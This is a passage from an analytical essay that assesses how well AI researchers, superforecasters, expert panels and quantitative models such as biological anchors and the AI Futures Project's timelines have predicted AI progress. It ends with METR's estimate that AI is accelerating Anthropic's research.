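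That answer gives no date, and it is compatible with AGI arriving soon. A researcher could believe that larger models would never be enough, and also that someone would find the missing method within five years. The meaning of "current approaches" has also become less clear, because developers have since put far more effort into reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and agents. People who see these as extensions of the methods of 2024 will think that scaling has done much better than the 76% expected, while people who see them as new methods can say that the 76% were right to think something more was needed.

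The advances in mathematics count against one common reason for the majority's view, that language models can only recombine what they have read. But they don't settle whether the majority is right, because AGI covers much more than mathematics, and on most definitions it has not arrived.

### Who answers, and what do they know?

In 2023, 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took its survey. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who don't worry about AI risk may not have opened the survey, and would probably have answered differently. Sarma and colleagues raise a related concern, that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

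Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that a 15% response rate is normal or better for a survey of this size. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid respondents and sent many reminders. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because they objected to the questions.

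Much of the argument has been about a different result, the median estimate of a 5% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covers that dispute. Grace's best evidence against bias there is that respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of superhuman AI gave the same median as everyone else. This doesn't directly test the predicted dates, which could be biased even if the risk estimates were not.

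The known response bias probably made the survey's HLMI date slightly later than a representative sample would have given. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, but they were only 84% as likely as the average person to respond. The mathematics results also suggest that enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. If they had, its forecasts should have been too early, but those for the hardest intellectual tasks were far too late.

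The objection that AI researchers are not expert forecasters has held up better. Researchers who publish a paper on image recognition get little practice at predicting technology thirty years ahead, and none at putting probabilities on their predictions. Grace and colleagues accept this and warn readers not to treat the survey answers as a reliable guide. They argue that governments and companies have to act on some guess about AI, and that guesses from many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

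Grace also points out that the answers differ so widely that most individual respondents must be far wrong, even if the group as a whole does better. Combining forecasts helps when some people guess too early and others too late. But in December 2024 at least half the respondents thought the solution of a great mathematical problem was about thirty or more years away, and averaging could not correct a mistake that so many of them shared.

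## How accurate have superforecasters and forecasting tournaments been?

AI researchers get little practice at forecasting, so it makes sense to ask people who are good at it. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. Since 2021, the organisers of several contests have asked superforecasters, AI specialists and interested amateurs what AI would be able to do by fixed dates, many of which have now passed.

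### Steinhardt's contest

A research group at Berkeley opened one such contest in August 2021 on the forecasting platform Hypermind. The group's leader scored the first answers a year later in *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022). Forecasters predicted the best AI score on each of four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions. The best model at the time of the contest's opening could solve 6.9% of them. The forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022, and the actual figure was 50.3%. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025.

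The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. They expected a score of 57.1%, and the best model scored about 68%. Progress on recognising actions in videos was somewhat faster than they predicted, but they were too optimistic about image recognition that resists deliberate interference.

The record MATH score was published on the day the forecasts came due. One day earlier, the best score was still about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Progress on a new benchmark can come in a single jump, and a forecaster who allowed for this would have given some probability to scores several times higher than the current one. Scores on LAMBADA, an older language test, had already risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year, as a reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out.

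Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had not tried very hard. The prizes were small, and Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could enter. But Eli Lifland, who took part, thought the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without that limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. Models' 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

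Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that they did well. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better, but the MMLU result was again far outside the range that Hypermind's forecasters gave. Their median for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing methods would already give 74.2%. Two results are too few to establish anyone's skill, but knowing what researchers could already build clearly helped in this case.

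### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was much larger. According to Hadshar, who wrote up its AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months. They worked in teams and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores. The table gives the probabilities that each group put on what actually happened in AI, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

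| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The score that models reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score that models reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score that models reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but still put every one below 50%. All four outcomes depended on the same kind of model, so misjudging them amounts to roughly one mistake. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, which models had passed by June 2023.

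Over all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. People who work on a technology may tend to be optimistic about it, so the experts' advantage in AI may reflect fast progress rather than better knowledge of the field. Experts on climate technology also expected more progress in their field than superforecasters did, but this made them less accurate because progress was slow. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50.

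Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend. The no-change rule did well because many questions concerned unlikely events, such as those involving nuclear weapons, or quantities that change slowly. It would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks.

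### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began asking people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI describes the 421 respondents as fairly junior and mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so one might expect them to overestimate progress.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
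|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using ordinary computer programs) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is expert level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13, on five of the seven tasks |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
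| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because most forecasters had a recent result to guide them. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* shows that about two thirds of the forecasters answered after that announcement.

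On SWE-bench Verified, many forecasters expected scores to rise quickly to the benchmark's ceiling. Epoch found that all the models it had tested could together solve only 87% of the problems, so a forecast of 88% required one model to do slightly better than all of them combined. On Cybench, forecasters misjudged companies' incentives as much as AI's capabilities. They thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these might suggest that their models were dangerous.

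The largest error was in revenue. Part of it came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The figure for December was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the December figure. The outdated starting figure therefore explains roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold in a year.

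### The expert panel's forecasts for 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has collected forecasts every month since June 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the members as computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists, alongside 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Todd, who joined in August 2025, compared many of the panel's forecasts with what had happened by October 2026 and concluded that nearly all had underestimated the speed of progress. The panel's publications broadly support his conclusion, though some of the misses look different on closer inspection.

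| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% around the start of the year |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $105 billion by August |
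| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |

The forecasts for FrontierMath were the clearest failure. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the typical expert gave only a one in four chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030. A model passed that score more than four years before then. Members of the public were further off, with a median forecast of a 50% score for 2030.

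Todd's own short-term forecast of 32% was probably more accurate than he thinks. The panel's question asked about 1 January 2026, not the end of 2026 as he says, so his forecast was only about nine points too low.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert forecast a top score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, compared with his own forecast of 23% for the end of 2026. But a reader commented on the institute's post that the hard set had only 15 problems, so one extra solution adds almost seven percentage points. The question also uses the highest score by any model, which is likely to include some luck because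 it is the best of many noisy scores. The experts' forecast was too low, but this is weaker evidence than FrontierMath.

AI models overtook the time-horizon forecasts less clearly than Todd suggests. Todd, who had predicted six hours, says most people expected three, which a model had already reached in April. Three hours was the public's median forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute reports 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, both slightly above Claude Mythos Preview's 3 hours and 6 minutes. The best models have very probably passed both forecasts since, because METR's November estimate of the 50% horizon was about a working week.

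Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) reports that revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion by August. Todd forecast $225 billion for the leading companies by December, which is close to what the same growth rate would produce if it lasted all year. He thinks his forecast may be too high.

Experts also underestimated how much people used AI at work, but only because they started from the wrong number. In the survey, they were given an estimate that AI assisted 2% of work hours in 2024, so their forecast of 4% meant that use would double. The researchers who had estimated 2% later revised their estimate to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. An increase from 4.1% to the actual figure of 5.7% is growth of about 40%. The experts overestimated growth, so their low forecast isn't evidence that they underestimated how quickly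 workplaces would adopt AI.

Superforecasters also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. In a panel survey published in February 2026, their median forecast was that AI would beat them on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Within months, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably matched them.

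### Why were the forecasts too slow?

Todd blames his early mistakes partly on uncertainty about the trend. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. He often forecast a pace halfway between the old and new ones, but the faster pace continued.

The panel's time-horizon forecasts a year later reflect the same expectation. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The panel expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of December, which is about 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months. That rate matches METR's trend since 2019 but is much slower than the trend since 2023.

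The experts' longer-range forecast was slower still, with an even chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Growing from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings, so even on the old trend the horizon would have reached eight hours around September 2027. The typical expert must have expected progress to slow well below any rate that METR had reported. Superforecasters expected faster progress here, with an even chance by 2028.

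Todd's other mistake, expecting benchmark scores to rise in a straight line, came from reading them on the wrong scale. A benchmark usually has a few easy problems, many of middling difficulty and a few very hard ones. As models improve steadily, the score therefore rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The log-odds of the score often rise at a steadier rate than the score itself:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

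Here p is the share of problems solved. A rise from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 to the log-odds, close to the 0.81 added by a rise from 10% to 20%. A rise from 10% to 12% adds only 0.20, though it is the same two percentage points as the rise from 2% to 4%.

Suppose a model's score goes from 2% to 4% in four months, and the log-odds keep rising by the same amount every four months. The next scores would be about 8%, 15%, 26%, 42%, 60%, 75%, 86% and 93%. The rise from 2% to 93% would take three years, and the score would roughly double at each step only while it is low.

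However, the scale can't explain all of the panel's error on FrontierMath, because the experts expected progress to slow markedly whichever scale one uses. The best model had solved 19% of the problems in April 2025, so the odds of its solving a typical problem were 0.19/0.81, or 0.23. The experts' median forecasts imply that these odds would grow by a factor of 2.5 a year until the end of 2025, 1.65 a year over the next two years and 1.35 a year after that.

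In the written reasons for their forecasts, one forecaster expected progress to flatten near the end of an S-shaped curve, and another doubted that AI companies cared about solving mathematics. Others thought language models lacked the creativity for advanced mathematics.

Base rates, or how often similar things happened in the past, can also favour slow forecasts. A superforecaster who assumes that the world will change little usually scores well on questions about elections or wars. In the persuasion tournament, some people extrapolated from the impressive models of the previous two years, while others gave more weight to about 75 years of over-optimistic predictions about AI. Choosing past cases that closely resemble the question matters more than whether a forecaster uses base rates at all. Failed predictions of human-level machines are a poor guide to benchmark scores. Other benchmarks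 are a better one, and an expert on the panel noted that MATH scores had risen from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023.

Panel members also spent little time on each question. The median was 44 minutes for a survey of around six questions, or about seven minutes per question, including a written explanation. Many questions required several dates and a range for each. Todd calls his own answers rushed. But lack of time is probably a minor cause, because participants in the persuasion tournament had four months and Samotsvety's forecasters were well paid, yet both groups underestimated progress in mathematics.

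### Where the forecasters did well

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. The panel's median expert also expected white-collar employment in the US to be 2% higher by the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if past growth continued. It is too early to score that forecast, but so far it has fared better than predictions of sudden mass unemployment. In the survey for 2025, people even overestimated social change, expecting the number of Americans who named technology as the country's main problem to increase fivefold.

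This success is less impressive than it looks, because someone who always predicts no change would also have been right. It is also consistent with the rapid growth in revenue, because annualised revenue of $105 billion is only about 0.3% of the US economy, which produces roughly $30 trillion a year. If revenue tripled in each of the next two years, it would reach about 3%. Predicting no visible effect would then be much riskier, even if much of the money came from abroad or replaced other spending.

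Some forecasters have also been accurate about what AI itself can do. Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421 people in the survey for 2025. In January 2026 she gave AI an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and a 20% chance of managing each of five harder ones. If those probabilities were right, AI should manage about five of the ten. She scored the predictions herself in mid-August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had clearly met two of them, by finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem in that year's Mathematical Olympiad. It had arguably met two more, by making a simple visual novel and producing mathematics good enough for a top journal. That total is about what her probabilities implied with four and a half months left.

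Cotra was less generous and judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Progress in mathematics was far ahead of her forecast, while progress in practical organisation was roughly on schedule. She found no clear case of an agent organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and thought planning a wedding was still far beyond what agents could do. She noted that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which probably made them easier for AI.

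### Does short-term accuracy carry over to distant dates?

The persuasion tournament's organisers hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. They found almost no relationship between people's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and how likely they thought AI, or any of the tournament's other risks, was to cause a catastrophe by 2100. But many of those questions had nothing to do with AI, so this was a weak test of whether people who are accurate about AI in the short term make better long-term forecasts about it.

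The survey for 2025 was a more direct test, because its questions were about AI. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it later. The AI Futures Project pointed out that the group as a whole had been about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030, which "would naively indicate" that AI was on track for 2030. The similar scores of people with earlier and later dates make that inference weak.

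Epoch's explanation is that forecasters can agree about test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland and the researcher Ege Erdil, for example, could both expect a model to solve nearly all of a programming benchmark next year. Lifland might see this as a large step towards automating AI research, while Erdil might think most of the work remained, and next year's score would not settle which of them was right.

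As in the surveys of AI researchers, long-range answers depended on the wording of the question. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a median 21% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey shortly afterwards, they gave a 13% chance that AGI would exist by 2070. The second question had a stricter definition of AGI, which required AI able to replace human labour fully or change the economy just as deeply, so the two answers may be consistent.

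One of the expert panel's best-known results has a similar problem. Murphy and colleagues describe a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but respondents were estimating what percentage of panelists would choose that description at the end of 2030. Someone certain that 23% would choose it, and that most would choose other descriptions, should also have answered 23%. After readers pointed this out, the institute reworded its summary.

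Near-term surprises have still affected forecasters' long-run expectations. Superforecasters and experts on the panel twice rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters' median year for AGI is now slightly earlier than the experts'.

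The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, though only five experts answered. If he does affirm it, the result will favor the experts, who gave it nine times as much probability. If he doesn't, the result will be hardly any evidence about which group to trust on AGI in 2050, because superforecasters gave that outcome 99% and experts 91%.

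## Why did quantitative models of AI timelines miss?

A quantitative model states its assumptions as numbers, so when its forecast fails, people can check which number was wrong. They can't do that when a forecaster gives only a date. Two of the most influential attempts to model AI timelines are Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors, from 2020, and the AI Futures Project's models, which began in 2025. AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can score the dates they predicted for it. But both relied on rates of progress that people have since measured, and Cotra and the AI Futures Project have moved their own forecasts by years.

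### Biological anchors

Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wanted to estimate when AI would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI with 2020 methods. Nobody could measure this, so she took several guesses from biology and weighted them by how plausible she found them. She based some on the computing power of a human brain. The most extreme was the total computation done by all animal brains in evolutionary history.

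She then estimated how fast developers would approach that amount. They can spend more on training, buy more computation per dollar, and find algorithms that need less computation for the same result. The product of the three is effective compute. If it grows by a constant factor each year, the wait is:

years = log(R/C) / log(s × h × a)

Here R is the computation required, C is the computation used in the largest training run so far, and s, h and a are the yearly growth factors for spending, computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency.

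Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the forecast growth rates with later figures from Epoch AI. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the figure was about 200%, which means they became three times as efficient. She was much closer on spending and hardware. Overall, effective compute should have grown 3.6-fold a year and actually grew 10.7-fold. The blog puts the distance from the AI of 2020 to AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. At constant growth rates, that gives these dates:

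| Growth rates used | Computing power, per year | Algorithms, per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 2.8× | 1.3× | 22 | 2042 |
| Computing power corrected | 3.6× | 1.3× | 18 | 2038 |
| Algorithms corrected | 2.8× | 3× | 13 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 3.6× | 3× | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting only the figure for algorithmic progress brings the date forward by almost nine years. Cotra's own median, around 2050, was later than the date in the table's first row, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly once training runs became very expensive.

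The estimate of how much computation AGI requires drew most of the criticism, but it affects the forecast date less than one might expect. If AGI needed a thousand times more computation, the date would be about five years later at the forecast rates and three years later at the corrected ones.

Cotra's figure for algorithms came mainly from a study of image recognition. By 2019, researchers could match the 2012 program AlexNet with 44 times less training computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers can't work directly on a transformative system that nobody has built, as they can on a narrow benchmark. With 68% instead of 30%, the first row of the table would give 2038, so her adjustment accounts for about four of the nine years. The rest of the error came from treating AlexNet's task as typical.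 Later research found that algorithmic progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found, than on easy ones.

She had warned readers that she had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed the warning and complained that she had "spent time on the wrong things". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that the model used single values for such quantities where it should have used ranges. This made the model overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

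The rest of the model has held up well. Cotra correctly expected larger training runs to produce much better AI, and companies to pay for them. She also asked how long the tasks would be that a system had to handle, years before METR measured time horizons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic, had expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant, and Astral Codex Ten judges that this hasn't happened. But nobody has tested whether a trillion-fold increase is enough for AGI. The corrected date of 2032 looks good mainly because it matches other forecasters' current estimates.

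### From the time horizon to a superhuman coder

By 2025 forecasters could extrapolate from what AI could do instead of comparing computers with brains. That April, the AI Futures Project published a model of when an AI company would have a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. One version extended METR's 80% time horizon, starting at 15 minutes and doubling every 4.5 months, until it reached the length each forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half, and Eli Lifland chose ten years.

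The authors gave roughly equal weight to two curves. In one, every doubling took the same time. In the other, the "superexponential" curve, each took 10% less time than the one before, so that n doublings took:

months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

The choice of curve matters a lot. This table uses 167 working hours per month and leaves out the model's other adjustments, such as AI's effect on research speed.

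| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

On the superexponential curve, making the target eighty times longer delays the superhuman coder by only eight months. As n grows, the formula approaches 45 months, when the horizon becomes infinite, so the curve reaches any finite target before then.

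The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, made this the centre of a long critique in June 2025. The model's starting point hardly mattered. If AI in early 2025 had managed one-second tasks instead of 15-minute ones, the model would have put Lifland's ten-year target only five months later. Every simulation also used exactly 10% rather than a range, though few numbers in the model had more influence. METR had so few data points that many curves would fit them and give very different dates. titotal also objected that a graph the project had used to illustrate the superexponential trend did not show the model's actual curve.

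AI Futures Project accepted some of this criticism in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. titotal had found a bug in how the model calculated the speed-up from AI, and fixing it made the median nine months later. All the corrections together, including some from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median for this version from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data, but argued that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

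They kept the superexponential curve and thought they should have given it more weight. They argue from METR's definition of task length as the time a person needs. By that definition, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. The horizon must therefore grow faster than exponentially at some point if such an AI is possible. This seems right, but it doesn't establish when the curve bends or how sharply, and the 10% depended on both.

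The horizon has since grown at least as fast as the model assumed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in February 2025. By April 2026, the constant doubling time would have raised that to two hours and the superexponential curve to about two hours and 40 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. METR changed its task suite in between, and one strong AI model's result isn't enough to tell which curve is right. Still, the result suggests that the forecast's weak point was less the speed of the trend than the conclusions drawn from it.

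### Later, then earlier

The project replaced the model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicts a superhuman coder three to five years later than the old model did, mostly because of changed assumptions rather than new evidence. In the comparison that gives a five-year delay, about two years came from expecting AI to have less effect on research before coding is fully automated. The old model had assumed that doubling research effort would double the rate of progress indefinitely, though each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Another year came from recognising that researchers also need computing power for experiments, one from expecting slower growth in computing power and staff, and one from changes to other parameters.

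From then on, the main milestone was the Automated Coder, which a company would value more than all its human software engineers. The forecasts soon moved earlier again.

| Published | Milestone | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, with Lifland's numbers | Superhuman coder | August 2027 |
| The same model, after corrections | Superhuman coder | November 2029 |
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder | About 2032 |
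| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 (all authors) |

Before the April revision, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029. The AI Futures Project explained that METR's new task suite and new models both suggested faster growth, so he cut the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

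In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had moved slightly earlier but changed little. They had added two methods for forecasting when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. The simple form of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift is 2, that the doubling time is five months, and that an Automated Coder would have an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives an arrival date of May 2028.

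All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which the authors found somewhat reassuring. But one person had guessed the inputs to all three, and the authors acknowledged they might have chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views.

Less than three months later, they expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. This is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, for which Lifland's median had been 2030, so the change was larger than the difference between the dates. Lifland and colleagues also gave chances of 35% to 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They named METR's assessment of Anthropic as the biggest reason.

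### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published the assessment on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews.

METR measured progress on well-specified tasks with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on the index had been rising by about 15 points a year, but from October 2025 it rose by about 29 points a year, according to 凤凰网's report of METR's graph in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

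Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. The acceleration is also hard to see in released models alone. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models could instead show steady progress apart from a single jump with Mythos. Data on unreleased models made the faster trend much clearer.

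METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and called this judgment substantially uncertain. Other factors had probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but Anthropic removed the supporting evidence from the public version. Anthropic also removed most of the other evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR about what caused the acceleration, which is the question that matters most to the forecasts.

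Anthropic's own estimates offer some support. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. But these estimates all rely on data from one company, and Google DeepMind had reported no significant acceleration in October.

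Attributing 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 to AI gives a speed-up due to AI of about 1.7. The AI Futures Project's August model had given this speed-up less than a 4% chance. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had also expected less, between 1.15 and 1.3 this year. The same calculation using the 1.4 for all developers gives 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range.

The model may have missed partly because of its input data. In August, Lifland and colleagues set current progress at 15 points a year on Epoch's public index, the same as Anthropic's rate before October 2025 on its own version of the index. If METR is right, progress inside Anthropic had been nearly twice that fast for ten months. Lifland and colleagues also looked for the mistake in their model, but reached no firm conclusion.

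They then made a new forecast from only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those futures was February 2027. This is a standard way to use new evidence, but it works badly when the evidence was so unlikely under the model. The few futures left are those with the most extreme assumptions, and they may match METR's figure for the wrong reasons. Simpler extrapolations, which don't have this problem, mostly gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

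### From doubled progress to tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers much more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates this speedup at about tenfold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Cotra first separates software from computing power. Better algorithms provide only part of the growth in effective compute. The rest comes from larger training runs, which AI had not sped up. If software normally provides a share w of the growth, doubling the total growth rate through software alone requires software progress to be 1 + 1/w times as fast. That factor is 3 if w is a half and 2.5 if w is two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.

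Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments contribute equally, in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function:

software progress = constant × √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling software progress requires four times as much labour and tripling it requires nine times as much, so the necessary uplift is 4 to 9. Cotra then raises it to about 10, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner and needs ever more effort to keep its pace. A tenfold uplift means each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is far more than hiring ten times as many people would achieve.

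The answer depends heavily on the inputs. The table uses Cotra's method without the final adjustment for harder ideas, and assumes that software provides half of normal progress. Her formula uses an exponent of 0.5 on labour. A higher exponent gives labour more weight and experiments less.

| Speed-up of all progress due to AI | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
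| 1.7 times | 3.5 | 5.8 | 19 |
| 2 times | 4.8 | 9.0 | 39 |

Cotra's formula gives an uplift of about six before the final adjustment when used with METR's central figures, which imply 1.7. It gives less than three with the estimate for all developers. Nobody has measured the formula's exponent well, and changing it from 0.7 to 0.3 multiplies the result by as much as eight.

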